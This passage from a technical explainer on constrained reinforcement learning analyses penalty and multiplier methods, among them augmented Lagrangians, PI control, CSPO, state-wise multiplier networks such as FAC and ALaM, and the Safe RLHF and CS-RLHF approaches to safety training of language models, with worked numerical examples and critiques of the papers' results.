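| Squared, $K = 18$ | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Exact, $K = 50$ | 0 | jumps from 0 to 50 | 50 |
| Barrier, $t = 10$ | 1 | infinite | undefined |
| Augmented, $\lambda = 4$, $\rho = 2$ | 3.8 | 4 | 4.2 |

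Augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO) is a 2023 version of PPO. *CSPO* criticises APPO for using $\rho$ to set both the strength of the penalty and how fast the multiplier changes. With $\rho = 2$, a violation of 20 would raise the multiplier by 40 in a single update. Giving the multiplier its own, smaller step size avoids this problem. For its own experiments, *CSPO* lists an APPO penalty factor of 0.2 and a separate multiplier learning rate of 0.035.

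### Proportional-integral control as an augmented Lagrangian

The proportional term of a controller and the squared term of an augmented Lagrangian both damp oscillation. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the two terms are essentially the same.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose the agent takes one gradient step on the augmented Lagrangian, then updates the multiplier with step size $\eta$, and repeats. Ignore the cut-off at zero for now. The weight that the policy trains on at step $k$ is

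$$m_k = \lambda_k + \rho g_k,$$

and the multiplier follows $\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta g_{k+1}$. Subtracting one weight from the next gives

$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \eta g_{k+1} + \rho\,(g_{k+1} - g_k).$$

This is the rule for a proportional-integral (PI) controller with integral gain $\eta$ and proportional gain $\rho$. In the mass-and-spring version of the running example, a proportional gain of 2 raised the drag from 2 to 4. The squared penalty with $\rho = 2$ has the same effect because it adds 2 to the curvature of the agent's objective.

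If the constraint requires the cost to equal a target, the two methods produce identical policies at every step when they start from matching values. This holds for Adam as well as plain gradient steps, because both methods give the optimiser the same gradients. If the constraint instead sets a limit on the cost, the methods set negative weights to zero at different stages of the calculation, so their training paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the methods can still settle at the same points, except in borderline cases where a constraint is exactly at its limit but its multiplier is zero.

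The result explains how a damped multiplier solves the cosine problem, which no fixed weight can solve. At the right multiplier for a limit of 0.5, the desired solution is a local maximum of the Lagrangian, with a curvature of −1.15. The plain multiplier update can't settle there because the negative curvature acts as negative damping and makes the oscillations grow.

A squared penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}(\sin x - 0.5)^2$ adds a curvature of $0.75\rho$ at the same point. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.54, the point changes from a local maximum to a local minimum, and gradient descent can settle there. A proportional gain above 1.54 has the same effect if the step sizes are small enough. Ramirez and colleagues confirmed that a PI-controlled multiplier led to the solution at every limit they tried, as long as the damping was strong enough.

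Under the general theorem, PI control can converge to any solution that is strictly better than its feasible neighbours and meets standard regularity conditions, provided the gain is above a threshold that depends on the solution. The method converges only to solutions of the constrained problem, but these are local, so a better policy may exist elsewhere. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove that a large enough gain removes oscillation near the solution, but that raising it further makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence.

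The threshold depends on the solution, which the designer doesn't know yet. In the cosine problem, the threshold changes a lot with the limit. At a limit of 0.9, the gain has to exceed 12. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using a schedule from the augmented Lagrangian literature that raises the factor whenever the violation hasn't shrunk enough since the last check.

### Where the equivalence breaks

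The proof assumes one policy step per multiplier update, but PPO takes many. A PI controller holds its weight fixed during those steps, while an augmented Lagrangian recalculates $\lambda + \rho g$ as the policy's predicted cost changes. From the second step onwards, the PI-controlled agent is therefore training on the plain Lagrangian. In the cosine problem with steps of 0.1, an error of 0.001 in $x$ would grow to about 0.08 after 40 steps with the weight fixed.

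The two methods behave differently even on the running example, which has no hilltop. Suppose the agent finds the best $x$ before every multiplier update, with $\eta = 1$ and $\rho = 2$. Under the augmented Lagrangian, $\lambda$ goes 0, 1, 1.75, 2.31 and approaches 4. Under PI control, $\lambda$ goes 0, 2, 1, 3.5, 1.25, 4.9, 0.8, 6.5, and the swings keep widening. A gain of 2 smoothed the one-step version, but this version is stable only with a gain below 1.5.

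PPO falls between these cases because it takes many steps per batch but limits how far the policy can move. Stooke and colleagues' experiments show that proportional control can damp oscillations in PPO, but they don't establish that it has the augmented Lagrangian's guarantees. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian whenever the policy takes several steps between multiplier updates, and that seems the safer default for PPO.

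### CSPO

Every penalty so far treats a violation of 10 the same way, regardless of how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. Yet the change in the policy needed to remove the violation depends on that sensitivity. Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO, ICML 2026) measures it and adjusts the penalty accordingly.

The method starts from a geometric question: what is the smallest change in the parameters that removes the violation? Near the current policy, a change $\Delta\theta$ alters the violation by about $\nabla g \cdot \Delta\theta$, where $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the cost. The smallest change that brings the violation to zero is

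$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\,\nabla g,$$

and its length is $g / \lVert \nabla g \rVert$. Removing the whole violation at once would be too aggressive with noisy gradients, so CSPO aims to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of it, between 0 and 1. It builds this correction into the objective as a squared penalty, alongside an ordinary multiplier. The effective weight is

$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha \max(0, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}.$$

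The gradient's length appears squared because the formula divides by it twice. The first division turns the violation into a distance in parameter space. The second cancels the length of $\nabla g$, because the policy update multiplies the weight by $\nabla g$.

For example, two policies might both have a violation of 10, with cost gradients of length 5 and 0.5. The nearest policies within the limit are then 2 and 20 units away. An unscaled squared penalty with a factor of 1 would push the first policy by 50 and the second by 5, so it pushes harder where less movement is needed. With $\alpha = 1$, CSPO's corrections are 2 and 20. This correction avoids overshooting when the gradient is large and speeds up the return to the limit when it is small.

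The scaling also makes the correction independent of the units of cost. If the designer multiplies all costs and the limit by 10, $g$ and $\nabla g$ both grow tenfold and the correction stays the same. The units of reward still matter, because larger rewards increase the reward gradient but not the correction. The fraction $\alpha$ has its literal meaning only for a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 and no reward term. In practice it measures how strong the correction is.

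#### Which solutions it keeps

When the policy is within the limit, CSPO's extra term and its gradient are both zero. *CSPO* uses this to prove that the modified problem has the same KKT points as the original, meaning the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. At these points, the policy meets the limit and the reward gradient equals the cost gradient times the multiplier. The multiplier still has to reach the right value, because it supplies the entire penalty weight at the limit, and the extra term helps only until it does.

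CSPO keeps the solutions but doesn't make all of them reachable. At the limit, its correction adds a curvature of $\alpha$ on the unsafe side and none on the safe side. In the cosine problem, the hill has a curvature of −1.15 and $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, so CSPO leaves the wanted answer on a hilltop, whereas an augmented Lagrangian with $\rho = 2$ would not. In the running example, where $\nabla g$ has length 1, CSPO raises the drag from 2 to at most 3, and only during a violation. This damping is useful, but a proportional gain or a larger $\rho$ could supply more.

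#### Choosing α

A larger $\alpha$ corrects smaller violations. *CSPO* shows that once the violation exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$, a small policy step is guaranteed to reduce it. On PointGoal, larger values of $\alpha$ reduced the cost faster but temporarily lowered the return.

The main experiments used 0.85 for tasks in which a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and 0.3 for navigation. The reasoning is that a running robot can break its limit suddenly and by a lot, while violations in navigation build up gradually. A designer who can't predict this can use an adaptive version:

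$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ J_C - d)}{d + \varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With a limit of 25, $\alpha$ is about 0.2 at a cost of 30, 0.6 at 40, and 1 from 50 upwards. Since $\alpha$ multiplies the violation, the extra weight now grows with the square of the violation. The correction is gentler than the fixed navigation setting until the cost reaches 32.5, and gentler than the running setting until it reaches about 46.

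In tests on eight tasks, the adaptive version kept to the limit about as well as the fixed one but did not consistently earn more reward. It saves the designer from having to choose a fixed value, but does not improve on a well-chosen one. It is poorly suited to limits near zero, where even a tiny violation sets $\alpha$ to 1.

CSPO also keeps the multiplier's starting value and step size as settings. Its agents reached similar returns and costs from starting values between 0.001 and 0.05, but at 0.1 they stayed too cautious and left part of the allowance unused. PPO with an ordinary multiplier was more sensitive to both settings. This makes sense because CSPO's correction handles some of the enforcement that would otherwise depend on the multiplier alone.

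#### The need for clean cost gradients

The squared length of the gradient is hard to estimate. Random errors in the gradient's many components don't cancel when squared, so they make the gradient look longer than it is. If the true squared length is 1 and the noise adds 3 on average, the estimate averages 4 and the correction is about a quarter of the intended size. The effect is worst where the true gradient is short, which is where CSPO is supposed to make its largest corrections. The correction can also be far too large, because the estimated gradient may be close to zero if a batch contains almost no unsafe events.

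To guard against this, the implementation adds a small constant to the squared length, keeps the resulting scale between fixed bounds, and averages it over successive batches. It calculates the scale once per batch and holds it constant during the policy's updates, so the extra computation is one gradient evaluation per batch. *CSPO* reports that sparse or discontinuous costs remain a weakness. A cost that counts rare collisions is therefore a difficult case, and one that measures the distance to obstacles should work better.

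The main objective multiplies the cost advantages by $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the pseudocode for the gradient scale omits this factor, a discrepancy that is worth checking before reimplementing the method. With a discount factor of 0.99, the omission would make the correction 10,000 times stronger before the bounds apply. If the released code follows the pseudocode, the bounds may determine the correction's strength more than the geometry does.

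### Factors that follow the violation rate

Several of these methods adjust the penalty factor during training. P3O's schedule only raises it. Exterior penalty policy optimisation (EPO), which *CSPO* also describes, mixes an exact and a squared penalty, trains a separate network to choose the mixture, and raises the overall factor towards infinity. A factor that only grows will eventually enforce the limit, but it can also end up far higher than necessary and make training unstable.

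*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) uses a factor that can rise or fall. The agent manages the engine and battery of a simulated hybrid vehicle over a trip of 3,605 steps. The battery has to finish between 54.8% and 55.2% charged, so the agent learns only at the end whether it met the constraint.

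For each update, the agent makes 48 attempts at the trip. The algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average and subtracts the attempt's scaled violation multiplied by a factor $K$. It then raises $K$ by 1% if fewer than 99% of the attempts met the constraint, and lowers it by 0.5% otherwise. A separate multiplier penalises the average size of the violation.

Rownak and colleagues work out when such a schedule stops drifting. If a share $p$ of updates raise the factor, it stays level in the long run when

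$$1.01^{\,p} \times 0.995^{\,1-p} = 1,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.335$. The balance point depends only on the two rates, whatever the task. With 48 attempts, a 99% target means that every attempt has to succeed. So the factor holds steady only if about two thirds of all batches are perfect, which would take a success rate of roughly 99.2% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

The agents never came close to that rate. Over the last fifth of training, 75.4% of attempts met the constraint, averaged over four seeds. The factor therefore climbed to its cap of 0.1 within about 200 of the 800 updates in all four runs and stayed there, so for most of training it acted as a fixed weight. Raising the cap to 0.5, 1 or 2 made the results progressively worse, and letting the factor grow by 3% per update instead of 1% destabilised training.

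The method still did much better than PPO with a learned multiplier, which met the constraint in 27.4% of attempts. Its average return was within 3.7% of the optimum that the researchers calculated with full knowledge of the vehicle. But the separate multiplier spent most of training near its cap too, so the researchers had to sweep for a good value. With a single seed, 39.8% of attempts succeeded at a value of 100, 79.7% at 350 and 49.2% at 1,000. The four final runs, all at 350, ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%, so the drop on both sides of 350 is probably real. Rownak and colleagues attribute the decline at 1,000 to the noise that a heavy penalty on the final step adds to the gradients.

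## A separate weight for each state

All the penalties so far use the same weight in every state. This is enough for a limit on average cost. The agent can still act more cautiously near a hazard, because risky actions there have a higher predicted cost and so receive a larger penalty. But a single weight is not enough when the limit must hold separately from every starting state.

Suppose each episode of the running example starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the agent chooses a separate $x$ for each. The return is $-(x-3)^2$ in the first state and $-2(x-3)^2$ in the second. The cost is $x$ in both, and the limit is 1.

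| Weights | Cost in first place | Cost in second place | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 in both | 0.33 | 1.67 | −5.33 |
| 8 in both | −1 | 1 | −12 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 1 | −6 |

A weight of 5.33 meets the limit on average, but every episode that starts in the second state exceeds it. A single weight of 8 fixes this but makes the agent far too cautious in the first state. With a separate weight for each state, both costs equal the limit, with half the loss of return.

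### Feasible Actor-Critic

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, apply this idea to problems with infinitely many states. They first set aside states that no policy can make safe. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres per second, and 40 metres from twice that speed. If an obstacle is closer than that, the car will hit it whatever the policy does. Ma and colleagues call such states infeasible and impose the limit on all the others:

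$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(s) \le d \ \text{ for every feasible starting state } s.$$

Here $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of an episode that starts in state $s$. It is still an average over what may happen after $s$, so this constraint is weaker than a limit on the cost of every step.

Each state now has its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$, and the Lagrangian becomes

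$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[V^\pi(s) - \lambda(s)\,\bigl(V_C^\pi(s) - d\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$. At the solution, $\lambda(s)$ is zero where the policy has room to spare and can be positive only where the limit binds. In an infeasible state the violation never disappears, so the multiplier grows without end.

Since nobody can store infinitely many multipliers, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier. The algorithm, FAC, builds on SAC and repeats four steps:

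1. Act with the current policy and store each step in a buffer.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer and update the networks that predict future reward, $Q(s,a)$, and future cost, $Q_C(s,a)$, after an action $a$.
3. Update the policy to increase $Q(s,a) - \lambda(s)\,Q_C(s,a)$, plus SAC's bonus for random actions.
4. Less often, update the multiplier network's parameters, $\xi$:

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q_C(s,a) - d)\,\nabla_\xi \lambda_\xi(s)\bigr].$$

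The fourth step raises the network's output where the predicted cost is above the limit and lowers it elsewhere. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit that includes FAC, keeps the output positive by passing it through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$.

Ma and colleagues tested FAC on two Safety Gym tasks in which at most 10% of steps could be unsafe. Out of 100 test episodes, FAC exceeded that limit in 3 on the first task and 8 on the second, while PPO with a single multiplier exceeded it in 66 and 47. But FAC's returns were lower, at 17.1 and 7.5 compared with 20.5 and 11.0.

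The gap in safety is partly due to FAC's agents staying well below the limit. They were unsafe on about 6% of steps, while PPO's averaged 11.1% and 9.8%, so close to the limit that many episodes were bound to exceed it. PPO with a limit of 6% would have been a fairer comparison.

They prove that, when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-wise limits also meets the average limit. In that case, the best return with state-wise limits can't be higher than with an average limit. Their claim that it is at least as high, which they derive under convexity assumptions, can then hold only if the two returns are equal. In the two-place example, the state-wise limits lower the return from −5.33 to −6.

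In their 2022 evaluation of model-free methods, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of multiplier with the same underlying algorithm, which makes the comparison cleaner. The table gives the share of unsafe steps and the return after training, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | One multiplier | Multiplier network |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 27.2%, 897 | 1.1%, 979 |
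| Balancing a pole | 0.03%, 232 | 0.02%, 214 |
| Drone following a path | 5.8%, 241 | 6.3%, 218 |
| Navigation among hazards | 2.5%, 12.3 | 1.8%, 9.7 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 6.3%, 0.77 | 3.5%, 0.92 |
| Driving | 1.9%, 0.74 | 0.7%, 0.69 |

The network reduced unsafe steps on five of the six tasks, but it also reduced return on four. The difference was large only on the speed-limit task, where the single multiplier's results varied widely between seeds.

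The multipliers can also be used to identify risky states. In one episode, the multiplier rose above 2 as moving blocks closed in on the agent. Ma and colleagues treat a value above 2 as a sign that the state is infeasible. The agent turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks had passed. Researchers in autonomous driving have taken up the method. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds a multiplier network to PPO and uses its output to measure how safe a state is, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes FAC alongside the single-multiplier method.

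### Why a multiplier network is less stable

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the added instability to how a network generalises.

A network can't change its output for one state without affecting similar states. For example, a network with a single parameter $w$ might output $w$ in a state beside a hazard and $0.8w$ in a safe state nearby. The violation is 5 in the first state and −1 in the second. Separate multipliers starting at zero would rise in the first state and stay at zero in the second. The gradient step instead changes $w$ in proportion to $5 - 0.8 = 4.2$, so both outputs rise and the agent becomes too cautious in the safe state. An infeasible state makes this worse, because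 its multiplier never stops growing and keeps raising the multipliers of similar states.

Forgetting causes the opposite error, a weight that is too low. Once the agent has learned to avoid a hazard, it rarely goes there, and the buffer fills with safe states. Training on those states lowers the network's output everywhere, including at the hazard, so the agent has less reason to stay away. Like a single multiplier, each state's weight also lags behind its violation, and every late correction disturbs the neighbouring weights.

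The 2022 evaluation found that both kinds of multiplier were sensitive to their learning rate. Raising it could reduce performance sharply, and Zhang and colleagues report that the effect was especially strong in FAC. However, they tested the single multiplier on a speed-limit task and FAC in a driving simulator, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. They advise a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's. In their main runs it was 30 times lower, and they also updated FAC's multiplier network only once for every six policy updates.

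### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

The 2026 paper proposes a method called ALaM, which gives each state an augmented Lagrangian and changes how the multiplier network learns. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the strictest version of the constraint requires the predicted future cost, $F(s)$, to be zero in every starting state. The violation could then never be negative, so no multiplier could ever fall. The experiments relax the limit to $d = 0.1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps still breaks this limit.

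**The quadratic term.** With $g(s) = F(s) - d$, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{2\rho}\Bigl(\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\,g(s)\bigr)^2 - \lambda(s)^2\Bigr)\right].$$

The effective weight in state $s$ is $\max(0, \lambda(s) + \rho g(s))$, where $g(s)$ is the predicted cost minus the limit. If the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ is 1, $\rho$ is 5, the predicted cost is 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, the weight is 2. It returns to 1 as soon as the predicted cost falls to the limit, even if the multiplier network has not been updated.

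**The multiplier's target.** Every 200 policy updates, the algorithm computes the value each multiplier should have,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\,g(s)\bigr),$$

and takes five small gradient steps to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and this target. FAC's update has no such target. To first order, the change it makes to a state's output is proportional to the squared length of the network's gradient there. If that gradient is ten times longer in one state than in another, the same violation moves the multiplier a hundred times as far.

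The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. Where the target is above zero, the first regression step is the same as an ordinary gradient step multiplied by $2\rho$. Later steps would differ only if the target stayed fixed, but the published loss computes it from the current network. The cut-off at zero does have an effect, because a safe state whose multiplier is already zero has a target of zero and so no longer lowers the weights of hazardous neighbours.

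**The penalty factor.** After each round, the algorithm measures

$$v = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\max\bigl(g(s),\ -\lambda(s)/\rho\bigr)^2\bigr]}.$$

This counts both violations and any weight left over in states that are safely within the limit. If $v$ is greater than $1/\rho$, the factor $\rho$ rises by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, and it never falls. The test becomes stricter as $\rho$ grows, with the largest allowed $v$ dropping from 1 when $\rho$ is 1 to 0.2 when $\rho$ is 5. Going from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases, or about 32,000 policy updates.

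#### What the proof assumes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any policy the algorithm converges to is globally optimal. The multipliers converge weakly, so their averages over regions of states are guaranteed to converge, but their values in individual states are not.

The proof requires the return to be concave in the policy and the predicted cost to be convex, which is generally false for neural networks. The usual workaround is to rewrite the problem in terms of occupancy measures, but according to the paper, this is difficult with infinitely many constraints. The proof also requires the predicted cost to change continuously with the policy. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard can violate that condition in a deterministic environment.

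The theorem assumes that the network can represent every multiplier exactly, which rules out spillover. This is the most important assumption for the instability that ALaM is meant to fix. In the one-parameter example, with $\rho = 1$ and $w = 0$, the targets are 5 and 0. The closest fit is $w = 3.05$, which gives the safe state a weight of 2.4 instead of 0. A larger network can separate the two states better, but the theorem doesn't establish how well.

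#### The experiments

The tests combined ALaM with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. Four of the seven baselines were Lagrangian methods built on SAC: an ordinary multiplier, a PID-controlled one, an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier, and FAC's multiplier network. The others were P3O and two non-Lagrangian methods, one of them also built on SAC.

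ALaM had the best combination of return and cost when the researchers rescaled each task's results and averaged them over the last 10% of training. The ordinary multiplier and FAC's network oscillated strongly. PID control and the single augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillation but often lowered return. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final costs, and the rescaled averages don't show how close each method came to the cost limit.

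In another test, the researchers kept the quadratic term but trained the multiplier network with ordinary gradient ascent instead of regression. Training oscillated more, and both return and safety got worse. So the regression helps in practice, but the reason could be the cut-off, the larger effective step or the repeated steps.

Maps of the multipliers show the spillover. In a navigation task, ALaM's network gave high weights to obstacles and low weights to open space. At higher speeds, the high weights extended further from the obstacles, as they should, because braking takes longer. But FAC's network gave almost the whole area a high weight at high speed.

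### Balancing imitation against reward

A per-state weight can also control how closely a robot imitates a person, as well as how safely it acts. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), Zhao, Jin and colleagues trained robot arms while a person watched and took over when necessary. Copying the person speeds up early learning, but people are inconsistent at delicate moments, such as when hanging a knotted ornament on a small hook. The constraint therefore keeps the robot's action close to the person's, but allows a larger difference in states where the person's actions vary more.

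The policy, $\pi(s)$, minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Bigl(-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

where $\beta(s)$ is a network's prediction of the person's average action. The multiplier rises when the robot strays beyond the tolerance. In a cabinet-opening task, its average quickly rose above 1, so imitation dominated, and later settled at about 0.3 as reward took over.

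Zhao and colleagues gave the multiplier network a learning rate 100 times lower than that of the other networks, because its output could otherwise grow to extreme values. They took this setting from *State-Dependent Lagrange Multipliers for State-Wise Safety in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Seo and Choi, 2025), which uses such multipliers for safety. Zhao and colleagues' constraint is also easier to measure than FAC's, because it compares two actions in the same state, whereas FAC has to predict the cost of everything that follows.

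On the cabinet task, the robot reached a success rate of about 90% after 15 minutes of training, 10 to 20 minutes sooner than with two other reinforcement-learning methods. On the hanging task, it reached 100% after an hour, while a method based purely on imitation fell to 40% as it copied more of the person's mistakes.

To test the multiplier, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a constant 0.5 in a bin-closing task. The robot learned just as fast at first, then got worse as more poor interventions came in. This is evidence that the weight should change over time, but not necessarily that it should differ between states. A single multiplier for all states that started above 1 and fell to 0.3 might have worked as well, and the published curves show only averages over states.

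### When the extra network is worth it

If the limit is on a total, such as the energy a robot may use in a day, a multiplier network adds instability without solving a problem, because the designer doesn't mind in which states the agent uses the energy. If the limit has to hold from every starting state, simpler methods can be tried first, such as a stricter average limit, which would probably have closed part of the gap between FAC and PPO.

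Another option is an exact penalty in each state with one fixed factor. Its effective weight already varies between states, since it is zero wherever the policy meets the limit. In the 2022 evaluation, which used a factor of 5, 5.1% of steps on the speed-limit task were unsafe, compared with 1.1% for FAC. On the drone task, at most about 1% were unsafe, compared with 6.3% for FAC. The paper's two tables differ by a factor of two on that task, and this is the less favourable reading. The fixed factor earned more return than FAC on both tasks, and there was no second network to tune.

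A multiplier network makes most sense when states need such different weights that a single weight high enough for the worst state would destabilise training in the others. It also needs a cost that the agent can predict for each state, which is hard when unsafe events are rare. A designer can check whether states differ in this way by training with a single multiplier and testing the policy from many starting states. If the cost is too high almost everywhere, a stricter limit should be enough. If it is too high only in a few recognisable situations, such as approaching an obstacle at speed, there is a pattern that a multiplier network can learn.

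## Penalty weights in the safety training of language models

Developers often finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each episode is short, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Engineers first fine-tune the model on example answers to produce a reference model. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Finally, PPO or a similar method trains the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

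A single score for helpfulness and harmlessness hides conflicts between them. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about laundering money is also the most harmful. If annotators combine both judgements into one preference, their labels fix the balance between the two, and designers cannot adjust it.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues have annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons are used to train a reward model, and the harmfulness comparisons are used to train a cost model, which scores unsafe responses above zero. The language model is then trained to maximise average reward subject to a limit on average cost, with a multiplier $\lambda$ setting the trade-off between the two during training.

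The reward and cost models score only complete responses, so the whole reward and cost arrive at the last token. The algorithm estimates the expected cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores and divides the objective by $1+\lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do.

The multiplier's update differs from the plain rule. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to multimodal models with a similar training process, gives it as

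$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C - d).$$

Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive without a cut-off at zero, but it also makes the rate of change of $\lambda$ depend heavily on its current value. Suppose $\alpha$ times the violation stays at 0.1. The plain rule would add 0.1 to $\lambda$ at every update. Under the logarithmic rule, $\lambda$ takes about 90 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only nine more to pass 5. A low starting value therefore delays enforcement much longer than it would under the plain rule, and a persistent violation makes $\lambda$ grow faster and faster.

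The penalty for drift needs some care too. Its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the reference model's. A coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Dai and colleagues count half of this penalty as lost reward and half as added cost, so that after the division the agent maximises

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

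The pull towards the reference model then stays the same size as $\lambda$ rises. Relative to reward alone, though, the KL penalty's weight is $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which is $\beta$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and $5\beta$ when $\lambda$ is 9. Raising $\lambda$ thus makes the model more conservative in two ways, by penalising harm more and by holding the model closer to its starting point.

### A fixed penalty that acts only on violations

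Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against learning the multiplier, on the grounds that this requires tuning, makes training unstable and comes with guarantees only for an average over training. Their method, CS-RLHF, instead subtracts the exact penalty used in P3O, $K \max(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d)$, with a fixed factor $K$.

A fixed penalty factor is similar to a learned multiplier. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe constrained reinforcement learning as training against the worst multiplier in a bounded set, and prove that this is equivalent to the original problem if the set contains a right multiplier. With one constraint and a set running from 0 to $K$, the worst multiplier is $K$ when the policy breaks the limit and 0 when it stays below the limit. This is the penalty used in CS-RLHF, so its fixed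 factor behaves like a learned multiplier that is capped at $K$ and reacts instantly. Both fail in the same way if $K$ is below the right weight.

How large must $K$ be? Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$K \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The proof also assumes, without listing it as a condition, that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. Reward models can give negative scores, and in that case the factor has to be twice as large.

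In practice they set $K = 20$ without using $R_{\max}$. Their settings clip scores at 50. If rewards reach that size, the theorem allows a violation of 2.5. Their cost is a probability between 0 and 1, so this bound rules nothing out. P3O's condition that the penalty factor exceed the right multiplier is more useful here, but the designer has to know roughly what that multiplier is.

The penalty weight still has to be tuned. Pandit and colleagues chose 20 after trying several values, and they list among their limitations that the choice depends on the task. In their ablation, a weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) in the unsafe region. A fixed weight of 30 moved every response into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

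Under an ideal exact penalty, every factor above the threshold has the same best policy, so it wouldn't behave like this. Noise is one possible reason for the difference. The algorithm switches the penalty on whenever the average cost of a small batch exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the policy's true average cost is 0.4, and each batch has 16 responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 0.4. About 16% of batches will then exceed the limit by chance, so the average weight is roughly 3.2 with a factor of 20 and 4.8 with a factor of 30. The larger factor therefore pushes the cost further down, even though the policy is already within the limit.

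The published settings also list the limit as −0.4 and −0.5, although a probability cannot be negative. If taken literally, these limits would keep the penalty always on, and CS-RLHF would simply put a fixed weight on cost. The sign is probably reversed, because elsewhere the researchers treat a cost under 0.5 as safe, but anyone who reimplements the method should check the code.

### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

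Human judges compared responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model, so these results can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Pandit and colleagues then trained all four combinations of cost model and objective and tested them on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe, followed by the share they judged both safe and helpful.

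| Cost model | Learned multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 57.0%, 47.0% | 67.5%, 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | 71.0%, 64.5% | 91.5%, 85.5% |

Replacing the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. Changing the cost model raised it slightly more, by 14 points under the learned multiplier and 24 under the fixed penalty. The four systems ranked in the same order under WildGuard, an external safety classifier, so the result doesn't depend on the evaluators alone.

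This evidence favors the fixed penalty but is not decisive. The table has one figure per combination and no spread across seeds, and with 200 prompts each share has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The learned multiplier may also have been at a disadvantage with the new cost model, because violations measured as probabilities are small and a step size that suited the original, unbounded scores would move the multiplier slowly.

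Pandit and colleagues retrained the cost model on Safe RLHF's data and compared it with the original on 1,000 labelled responses. The original caught all 534 unsafe responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. The retrained model caught 526 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones. If a cost model marks nine in ten safe responses as unsafe, a multiplier may keep rising in response to violations that don't exist, and no choice of weight will correct the cost model's errors.

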